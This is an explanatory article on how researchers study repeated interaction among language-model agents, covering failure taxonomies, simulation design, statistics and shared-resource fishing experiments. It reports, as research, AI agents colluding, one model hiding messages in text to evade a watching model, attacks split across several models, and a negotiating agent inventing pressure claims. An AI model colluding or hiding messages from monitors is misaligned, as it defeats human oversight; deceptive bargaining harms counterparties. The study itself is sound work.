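# Interaction among AI agents over many turns as a subject of AI safety research

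## What repeated interaction between AI agents is and why it is studied

In repeated interaction between AI agents, two or more AI programs exchange messages and actions over many steps, each responding to what the others have just done. Most of these programs now run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such an *agent* is a language model with instructions, some memory and the means to act, for example by sending messages, running code, editing files or placing orders. It runs repeatedly without a human approving each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. Agents whose actions affect one another's inputs or results form a *multi-agent system*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of AI agents already trade assets and recommend actions to military commanders,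 although such deployments were still fairly rare at the time. Safety researchers study these systems because a model that behaves well alone can behave differently once other agents supply its inputs.

In this research, a *turn* is a single message or action by one agent, and a *round* is one turn by every agent. A *run* is one complete execution of an experiment. An agent's *history* is everything it can see of earlier turns, whether in its context window (the text the model processes before producing its next output) or in stored memory such as a file of notes.

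### The interaction loop

Suppose it is agent *i*'s turn. The model's input has three parts: the agent's instructions *cᵢ*, its history *hᵢ*, and *oᵢ*, whatever it now observes, such as a new message or the result of a calculation. The agent's *policy*, written *πᵢ*, assigns a probability to each action that could follow from that input, and the next action *a* is a random draw from those probabilities:

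a ~ πᵢ( · | cᵢ, hᵢ, oᵢ)

The action changes the environment, which includes shared files, account balances and messages in transit, from a state *s* to a new state *s′*. The rule *T* describes how the environment responds, again with some room for chance:

s′ ~ T( · | s, a)

Every other agent *j* then observes some part of the new state, oⱼ = Oⱼ(s′). The part it observes depends on which agents it can communicate with and which files it can open. That observation is included in agent *j*'s input on its next turn and stays in its history for as long as the memory lasts. If each agent also has a payoff, game theorists call this structure a partially observable stochastic game.

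The loop does not require the language model to change, and the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay the same throughout a run. If an agent acts differently at turn 40 than at turn 1, the cause is a different input or the random sampling of its output.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, released software that implements one version of the loop. Each agent has its own context and a queue of events, which are tasks or messages from other agents. When an event arrives, the software adds it to the agent's context, calls the model, and carries out any actions requested in the model's output. Agents cannot see one another's internal reasoning, so they exchange information only through messages and shared files. A run ends when every queue is empty or time runs out. If the experimenter has chosen fixed rounds, it can also end after a set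 number of rounds.

A small trade illustrates the dependence between turns. A buying agent has instructions to buy 100 office chairs for at most $50 each. A selling agent has instructions to get the highest price it can, but never less than $42 per chair. The listed price is $60 per chair.

At turn 1, the buyer's input contains its instructions and the listing. The buyer offers $40 and mentions a cheaper supplier. At turn 2, the seller's input contains its own instructions, the listing and the buyer's message. The seller asks for $55 and adds that another customer will take the stock tonight. At turn 3, the buyer's input contains a good deal of text that its principal never wrote, including a counter-offer, a deadline and the buyer's own remark about a cheaper supplier, which it may have made up. The buyer then offers $49.

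If the seller had replied "$50, and take your time", the buyer's input on the third turn would have been different, and the same model with the same instructions might have offered $45. The opening offer was also a random draw, so a new run might open at $44 and lead to a different conversation. Researchers studying group outcomes therefore count runs rather than turns. Fifty turns from one negotiation all follow from the same opening, so they are not fifty independent observations.

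### Why tests of single agents leave the matter open

In an ordinary safety test, a tester writes a prompt and grades the model's response. In a long exchange between agents, most prompts depend on the agent's own earlier outputs, so the tester cannot write them in advance. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that this feedback can magnify deviations too small for a single-model test to catch. Their paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later. Feedback of this kind does not require sophisticated AI. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon in 2011 that kept adjusting to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million.

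To illustrate such a spiral with invented numbers, suppose one program always prices a book 1% below its rival and the other always prices it 25% above. Each cycle multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 cycles. A tester who gave either program a fixed competitor's price would have seen it return a sensible price.

The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes change greatly when the same roles, under the same rules of conduct, take their turns in a different order. This effect does not by itself establish the much stronger conclusion in the paper's title, that the pattern of interaction matters and the quality of the model does not.

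Expected future dealings also change an agent's incentives now. Suppose a seller gains $5 by shipping a worse chair, then loses $2 of profit on each later order because the incident is in the buyer's history. Cheating is profitable if the seller expects no later orders, but not if it expects three or more. A test of a single exchange covers only the case with no later orders, so it can overstate or understate how badly agents would behave in repeated trade. The prospect of further trade may restrain an agent that would cheat in a one-time sale, but it may also make it worthwhile for two rival sellers to stop undercutting each other.

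Some properties belong to a group and to none of its members. For example, inspecting one driver won't reveal whether two cars keep to the same side of the road. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2025 result published in *Science Advances* in which populations of language-model agents settled on social conventions that were in no agent's instructions. Capabilities can belong to a group too. Hammond and colleagues point to cyberattacks that someone splits into steps and distributes among several models, with each step harmless enough for a well-behaved model to carry out.

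Researchers use the term *composition* for the question of whether a property that each agent has alone, such as following safety rules, also holds for the group. The question has a mathematical answer for some properties. Differential privacy, for example, is a formal limit on how much a system's output reveals about any one person, and theorists have worked out how the privacy losses add up when several systems handle the same people's data. Hammond and colleagues note that the corresponding question for fairness is little understood. The evidence on obedience to safety rules is experimental, and it gives reason to doubt that what holds for a single agent holds for a group. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that the same model behaved very differently alone and as another agent's subordinate.

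### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Most of this research now uses a classification from a report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how the agents' goals relate to one another. A goal here is whatever an agent's instructions or training direct it towards.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal. Agents share a goal if they win or lose as a team, but not if each seeks the same prize for itself. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this failure with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving practice, in which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian practice, in which they pull to the left. Either convention would have been safe if both copies had followed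 it. Working from a vision model's descriptions of road scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the mismatch, the result illustrates how badly a clash of conventions can turn out but doesn't measure how often one will arise.

*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ. It includes any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This benefits the user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table and the restaurants sit half empty. Economists and psychologists call this a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each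 party gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is a market, where customers benefit when sellers compete, but the idea applies wherever one AI system is supposed to check another. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise, Motwani and colleagues (2024) had one model hide a message in innocent-looking text for a second model to decode while a third model watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18%, and the much weaker GPT-2 never. The experimenters had told the models to hide a message, so the results do not show whether a model would do so unasked.

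The scheme does not include cooperation between agents whose interests are completely opposed, because one can gain only what another loses, which leaves them nothing to cooperate on.

The distinctions matter partly because greater capability should affect the failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because those failures come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

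Alongside the failures, they list seven risk factors that can operate whatever the agents' goals are: information that some agents have and others lack; network effects, through which a small change in one place alters the whole group; selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour; feedback loops and other destabilising dynamics; difficulty in making believable commitments; goals or capabilities that emerge only in the group; and new openings for attackers. They note that the list is incomplete and that the factors overlap. The list matters because some failures have little to do with goals. For example, two agents whose conversation wanders off topic over 200 turns are not in conflict, and they are not exactly miscoordinating. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risk classifications that its maintainers continue to extend, now has a separate category for multi-agent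 risks and describes it using the same three failures.

### Where the field comes from

The oldest source of this research is the theory of repeated games, which game theorists developed from the 1950s on. Its central finding is that players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation that would fail if they met only once, because each can base its next move on the other's last one. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea by pitting computer programs against one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. The winner, called Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

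*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) traces computer scientists' work on artificial societies from the simulations of the 1970s and 1980s, through the systems for auctions, negotiation and disaster response of the 1990s and 2000s, to programs that learn to communicate and collaborate. These learning programs are part of *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents improve by trial and error in the same environment. Unlike an agent learning alone, none of them faces a stable problem, because each agent's progress changes the conditions under which the others learn. Much of this research gave all the agents a common goal. Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that mixed motives deserved study as well, and Dafoe and colleagues were still making that case in 2020.

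Two research agendas that year connected these lines of work to the long-term effects of AI. In May the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced a report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (CHAI, 2020). It treats alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its principal intends, as delegation from any number of people to any number of systems. Most earlier work had assumed one person and one system. In December Dafoe and colleagues proposed "Cooperative AI" as a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wrote that this requires the ability to understand others, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. They also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

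At that point most artificial agents still played games with only a few possible moves. That changed in 2023, the year *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives for AutoGen and MetaGPT, two frameworks that let language models work together in assigned roles, and for Generative Agents, a simulated town whose inhabitants were language models. Such agents can talk to one another about anything, in ordinary language, without being trained together first. The older theory still describes their incentives, but Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that older methods, in which learning agents reward one another for cooperating, had not yet transferred to language-model agents to any real extent.

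### Should single-agent alignment come first?

Some alignment researchers think effort would do more good on individual agents than on their interactions. They argue that better rules for conversation will not make a group of unreliable agents reliable. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that even one advanced AI system will do what its principal intends, a problem that Hammond and colleagues themselves describe as far from solved.

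A bolder version is that solving alignment would also remove most of the multi-agent problem. An agent that was both competent and faithful to its principal would see a ruinous price war coming, say so, and look for a deal. Its principal could even ask it to invent better forms of cooperation. People with different interests trade far more often than they fight, and it is not obvious why agents that represent them loyally should do worse.

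AI agents can clash because they are loyal to principals with opposed interests. For example, two fishing companies might share a stock of fish and each leave its decisions to an agent. If both agents hold back, each company earns $10 million. If one overfishes while the other holds back, the first company earns $11 million and the second earns nothing. If both overfish, each company earns $1 million. Whatever the other agent does, an agent earns its own company $1 million more by overfishing, so two perfectly loyal agents both overfish, and their companies together earn $18 million less than if both had held back. If the $10 million were $1,000 million and the $11 million were $1,001 million, the agents would make the same choices, but the loss would grow to $1,998 million.

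*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) states that even when every principal has perfect control of its agent, the principals' joint loss can be arbitrarily large at the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The paper adds that this can happen even when the agents' preferences are arbitrarily similar.

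One objection is that the fishing agents had no way to sign a contract, and that both would hold back if they had an enforceable one. The question is then whether agents will have ways to bind themselves, and whether work on alignment alone would provide them. In March 2021 Andrew Critch published a story about this, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, in which automated companies compete until they no longer serve anyone. As he explained it, each board tells its automated chief executive to consult it less often, because consultation is slow and rivals are fast. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none can arrange it. Critics answered that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, since a faithful chief executive would have warned its board. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A system that gets each decision right with probability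 0.9999 has almost no chance of getting a million in a row right, and competition lowers the probability.

The formal result is sound, but it shows only that alignment is not sufficient. It does not establish how much harm would remain if every agent were aligned, and the two sides have argued that question mostly from intuition. The objection should be strongest where one principal owns all the agents and gives them a common goal, because the fishing example does not apply there. Yet Srinivasan and colleagues studied such teams and found that tests of a model on its own did not predict how a team of copies of that model would behave.

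## How a population of agents is simulated

Tests of single agents are a poor guide to how a group behaves, so researchers simulate the whole group and record what happens. In a *population simulation*, many agents interact in an artificial environment under rules that the researcher sets. Social scientists have built such models for decades, but they used to write every tendency by hand, including whom an agent talks to and when it cooperates (Ye, Cao and colleagues, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, 2026). A language model now produces that behaviour from a written description, though the researcher still has to build the rest of the simulation.

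### Instructions and memory

Each agent needs a model, a set of instructions and a *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the code that assembles the model's input, processes its output and calls outside tools.

The format of a character description can greatly affect how an agent behaves. Ye and colleagues had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as a strategic player out to maximise its own payoff, with the same description written as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format moved the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another model's rate by 1 point.

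The best-known design for an agent's memory comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). The study put 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 into Smallville, a simulated town with houses, a café and a college. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job and acquaintances, which the software split into separate memories. One agent, Isabella, also started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, with a plan to run for mayor.

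Everything an agent perceived went into a *memory stream*, a dated list of short sentences. The whole list would not fit in the model's context window, so the software scored the memories and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking out a crush. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

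Suppose a neighbour asks an agent about its weekend plans. Using invented numbers, yesterday's party invitation gets 0.3 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.9. The sentence "the refrigerator is empty", from a minute ago, gets 1.0, 0 and 0.1, a total of 1.1. If the prompt has room for only one, the invitation goes in.

A memory that isn't retrieved has no effect on what the agent does next. In Smallville, an agent called Tom retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but not the conversation where he had heard about the party. When asked about the party, he said he wasn't sure there was one, but that if there was, he had to talk politics there.

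Reflection and planning also added to the memory stream. In *reflection*, which ran two or three times a day, the software prompted the model to list questions that an agent's 100 latest memories could answer, retrieved the memories relevant to those questions and stored the model's conclusions as new memories. In *planning*, the model outlined the agent's day in five to eight parts and then broke each part into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues explain that without a plan, an agent would eat lunch at noon and again at 12:30 and 1.

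In a test of the design, 100 people ranked the agents' interview answers by believability. The complete version was rated 29.89, on a scale similar to the one used for chess players. Removing reflection lowered the rating to 26.88, removing planning as well lowered it to 25.64, and an agent without any of its memories got 21.21. Answers that paid workers wrote in character got 22.95. The ratings show that memory makes agents more convincing, but they don't measure whether the agents behave as real townspeople would.

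### Turns, rounds and the game master

The researcher next decides which agents can communicate with each other, a pattern called the *topology*. In Smallville, the topology depended on where the agents were. A server tracked each agent's position and sent the agent a description of whatever was within a set visual range. In other designs, every agent can message every other, or the population is divided into groups that never meet.

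The order in which agents act is a separate choice. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements available in Concordia, an open software library developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Agents can all act at once, like traders submitting simultaneous orders, take turns, as in a conversation, or act whenever they like, as on social media. If the two agents haggling over office chairs had acted at once, each would have named its opening price without seeing the other's.

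Something also has to determine what an action does. If an agent's output is "Alex makes breakfast", the programmer is unlikely to have written a rule for it. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space using Concordia*, gave this job to a *game master*, named after the person who runs a game such as Dungeons & Dragons. The game master does the work of the rule *T* and the observation function *O* in the interaction loop. It has its own memory and runs on a language model. Given a description *z* of the world and an agent's action *a*, it generates a sentence *e* stating what happened:

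e ~ p( · | z, a)

Here *p* is the model's probability distribution over possible texts. If Alice's action was to go shopping, *e* might be that she met Bob in the cereal aisle. The game master then updates its description of the world and sends each agent what that agent would have noticed, which may be nothing.

Free text is a poor way to keep track of quantities, so the researcher also names some *grounded variables*, such as cash, votes or the number of fish in a lake. The game master records these and checks every change. If the buying agent has $4,000 and announces that it is paying $4,900 for 100 chairs, the game master can refuse the payment and tell the agent why.

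Designers can write any part of the game master in ordinary code and leave the rest to a language model. Code is predictable but handles only actions that someone foresaw, whereas a model can handle nearly any action. However, the model's tendencies become part of the environment. If it tends to write that apologies succeed, for instance, the agents will look better at mending quarrels than they are. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia to recreate the constraints of laboratory experiments, with a single model, Gemma 2, producing both the participants' behaviour and the game master's output.

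Even with a good referee, some outputs will be unusable, so the software needs a fallback. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents need energy to stay active, averaged 3.27 errors per run when the agents competed and 2.80 when they cooperated. Those numbers are small, but if the fallback is something like "do nothing", readers of the results could mistake an error for restraint.

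Finally, the researcher fixes the number of rounds, decides whether to tell the agents that number, and has the software log every prompt, message and action for use in scoring. At the end of two game days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party and the election. They then searched each agent's memory for the conversation in which it had learned of them, to rule out agents that had falsely claimed to know. Knowledge of Sam's candidacy had spread from one agent to eight, and knowledge of the party from one to thirteen. Five of the twelve invited agents attended the party.

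### Agents as stand-ins for people and as the subject of study

Park and colleagues simulated a population of agents to create believable substitutes for people, whereas safety researchers mostly want to learn about the agents themselves. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues call someone with the first aim a Simulationist and someone who wants to compare AI systems an Evaluationist, and they argue that no single scenario can serve both equally well. The Concordia contest, which compared agents in situations where their interests partly conflicted, was Evaluationist.

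Smallville's agents were too agreeable. Isabella, a café owner, rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she later professed an interest in English literature that she hadn't started with. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow instructions. This agreeableness is a flaw if the goal is to simulate a café owner, but it is also a finding about the model. A company about to deploy the same model as a purchasing agent would want to know that it adopts the wishes of whoever is talking to it.

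Likewise, the 76-point effect of formatting undermines any claim about human cooperation that rests on one version of the prompt. It also gives anyone deploying GPT-5.2 a reason to test the exact prompt their agents will have.

Researchers who use agents to simulate people have to show that the model acts like a person and that the simulated setting resembles the real one. The first problem doesn't arise in research on the agents themselves, because the experiment can use the same model, harness and instructions as the deployment. Whether the setting is realistic remains an open question. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls simulation possibly the best tool available before deployment, but adds that more complex simulations are harder to match to any particular deployment.

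### Isolating a cause

When a run ends badly, researchers cannot tell from the outcome alone which part of the set-up was responsible. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose looking for the cause in local interactions, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Designers control many features of these interactions: who can address whom, which outputs each agent sees and how soon, whether turns are simultaneous, what agents remember, which tools they have, and how they are scored.

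Under the proposal, a researcher picks a harmful group outcome and writes down local rules that might be enough to produce it. The researcher then simulates a population of agents under those rules, changing one rule at a time. If, for example, the outcome disappears when agents can no longer see one another's choices, seeing those choices was probably part of the cause. The researcher can then use the same set-up to test remedies, and finally compares the simulation with data from deployed systems.

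One example concerns herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what others chose. Agents repeatedly browsed a feed of 48 news items and decided which to endorse. The experimenters shuffled the feed on every visit and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements. Position mattered most, since the agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. A visible endorsement made an item more likely to be chosen if it was near the top, but further endorsements had no systematic effect, and agents almost never chose popular items low in the feed.

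It is less clear that this explains herding. An agent alone with a feed could also prefer items at the top, and because the order was random on every visit, that preference alone would spread endorsements across different items. It would produce convergence only if all the agents saw the same ranking, as in a feed sorted by popularity. Pierucci and colleagues do warn that an attacker could manipulate a ranking, which seems the better use of their result.

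This approach comes from older simulations such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which the modeller wrote down every rule that the agents followed. With language models, the researcher specifies only what each agent sees and when. The agents' responses come from a model that nobody can write out as rules, so a cause found with one model may be absent in another. Even if a set of rules produces the outcome in a simulation, something else may produce it in real systems, so Pierucci and colleagues also require evidence from those systems.

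Changing only one thing in a simulation is hard. Switching off communication, for example, also removes the text that conversations would have added to the agents' histories. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) added a third condition to deal with this problem in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave eight copies of one Qwen3 model the task of dividing $10 million among community projects. The copies differed only in which of two private briefs they received. The agents talked in pairs in each of 30 rounds, and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets before and after.

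Agents that talked shifted their answers by 0.92 points more than agents that received the same briefs and then did nothing. This difference is summed over five personality traits, so it averages about 0.18 points per trait. In a second scenario, about retraining workers, the difference was 0.91. In a third condition, agents made as many calls to the model as the agents that talked, but wrote privately and had no partner. Their answers still shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more in the two scenarios than those of the agents that did nothing. About three quarters of the effect therefore appeared without social contact, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the third condition, the whole shift would have looked like the influence of other agents.

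If every agent reads every message, going from 10 agents to 20 also doubles the text each agent has to process, so the researcher may need to cap the number of messages an agent receives. To study the mix of models, the researcher can replace the model behind a single agent while keeping that agent's instructions, memory and place in the topology.

### How many observations a simulation provides

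Suppose a researcher completes 10 runs with 100 agents each and gives every agent a score, such as the profit it made. The 1,000 scores are unlikely to be independent, because the agents in each run have read one another's messages. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term *pseudoreplication* for treating such scores as independent observations.

The correction comes from survey research. Let ρ be the share of the total variation in scores that lies between runs:

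ρ = variance between runs / (variance between runs + variance within runs)

For runs of equal size, with *m* agents each, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average, as approximately 1 + ρ(m − 1). Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.5:

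1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 50.5 ≈ 20

The margin of error is therefore about seven times as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent agents, since √50.5 ≈ 7.1. Other values of ρ give the following results for the same 10 runs:

| Correlation within runs (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 20 |
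| 1 | 100 | 10 |

Among students taught in groups, ρ usually lies between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Copies of one model may differ less from one another than students do, which would make differences between runs a larger share of the total variation. Even a moderate correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), language models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times, and a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective 407.

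Adding agents to each run barely increases the effective sample size, which is still about 20 for ten runs of 1,000 agents with ρ at 0.5. Twenty runs of 50 agents have an effective sample size of about 39, although they use no more agents in total than the original ten runs.

The formula applies when whole runs receive different treatments. If the researcher instead gives half the agents in every run a different instruction, both halves share the same history, and comparing them within each run removes much of the variation between runs. But the two halves talk to each other, so the instruction can affect agents that never received it.

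Some outcomes can be measured only for the whole group, such as whether a shared fish stock collapsed or what price a market settled on. Each run then provides one observation, so ten runs provide ten, however many agents took part, and ρ doesn't apply. If the stock collapsed in 7 of the ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of collapse extends from about 35% to 93%.

With very few runs, no result can be convincing. Zheng and colleagues compared eight runs with conversation to five without, and in the community-projects scenario all eight averages were higher than all five. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, so the probability of getting that division by chance is 1 in 1,287, or 0.0008. Their smaller experiment had three runs in each group. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and a two-sided test has to count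 the most extreme division in each direction, so the lowest possible p-value was 2 in 20, or 0.10.

By this standard, Smallville was a single observation. The party news reached thirteen agents in one run, and in another run it might have reached five or twenty. Repeating the simulation would have been expensive and slow, since the two game days cost thousands of dollars and took several days to compute. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes reliance on single runs as a critical limitation of earlier work. The study simulated 30 days of an online technology forum 30 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events.

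## Cooperation and free-riding over many rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward *R* of 3 points. If both defect, each gets a payoff *P* of 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff *T* of 5 points and the other player gets 0.

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have gotten by both cooperating.

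### What repetition makes possible

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can stand for impatience, or simply for the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player that keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

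A player that defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating pays at least as well if the first sum is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

When δ is one half, a player expects one further round on average. If it defects, it gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in that later round, so it is indifferent between defecting and cooperating. With any higher δ, the threat of retaliation is enough to deter defection.

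The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before then has no later benefit, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters who want to study cooperation therefore often hide the number of rounds.

Permanent retaliation also works badly when agents make mistakes, which matters for language models because each action is a random draw. If two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, the probability that they are still cooperating after 50 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

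Cooperation is only one of the stable outcomes. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however much they value the future, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Exploitation can be stable too. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every fourth, and any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. The exploiter averages 3.5 points per round and its partner 2.25. A patient partner accepts this because permanent defection would give it only 1 point per round.

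The general result is the *folk theorem*. If players care enough about the future, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every set of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. These equilibria include both good and bad outcomes, and the theorem does not predict which will occur, so researchers have to run experiments to learn which one a group of language-model agents will reach.

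### Fishing from a shared lake

Social dilemmas with more than two players often involve a shared resource that the players can use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A run lasts at most 12 months. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, and the software carries out all five choices at once. The agents then see who caught what and discuss it, after which the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and fishing ends.

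The group can take half the fish each month without shrinking the stock, so a full lake supports a catch of 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 15 tons, the 25 tons left grow to only 50, and the sustainable catch drops to 5 tons each. If all five agents then take 10 tons each, which was sustainable a month earlier, they empty the lake.

An agent can retaliate against overfishing by fishing more itself, but that also hurts the agents that kept to the limit.

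Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of three versions of the game: the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month or two. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month caught 20 tons each on average, but each could have caught 120 over the year.

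A good part of this overfishing probably came from bad arithmetic rather than greed, and an agent that destroys its own future income by mistake isn't free-riding. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch with no group involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long their groups survived.

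Survival increased by four months on average when one sentence was added to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?" However, the sentence also gives the agent the sustainable limit, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of help with the arithmetic.

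Conversation helped as well. Among the four models that survived most often, removing the monthly discussion increased overuse by about 22%. But the norms that agents agreed on were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch over the whole run fell by almost half.

### What newer models do with the same lake

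Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave a harder version of the fishery to eight newer models. Each agent needs 7 tons per round, and one that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good. Five agents need 35 tons and a full lake yields 50, so there is enough for everyone. Each model had five runs:

| Model | Runs that reached round 12 with nobody starving | Runs that reached round 12 with at least one agent | Rounds in which the group overfished |
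|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 4 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Of the 40 groups, 21 (52.5%) survived intact. This rate is not comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because the 2024 game had no starvation rule and GPT-4o's figure includes the pasture and river scenarios, which models found harder. Five of the eight models are their developers' smaller versions, so the best models of 2026 might do better.

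How groups fail is more informative than their average result. In 2024, a single agent running on one of the weaker models often took more in a month than the whole group could sustainably catch. Rehm found this in at most about 1% of catches. Groups of newer models overfish when several moderate catches add up to too much. Groups running Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents lasted to the end, because the rest didn't catch enough to live on.

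Rehm also let agents propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. With a full lake, lawmaking raised intact survival from 52.5% to 75%, although the improvement loses statistical significance after correction for the study's six comparisons.

When the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons, it could feed only four agents, and just one group in 40 avoided starvation. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but the group almost always voted the proposal down. To find out why, Rehm showed voters different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent that would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Voters mostly understood what they were approving, since two thirds of those who saw the delayed version mentioned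 the expulsion in their explanations.

A one-sentence reminder had an even larger effect on self-sacrifice. Under the worst scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time when reminded of their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when reminded of their own interests. Calling a model cooperative or selfish therefore makes little sense without specifying its instructions.

### Free-riding and reasoning

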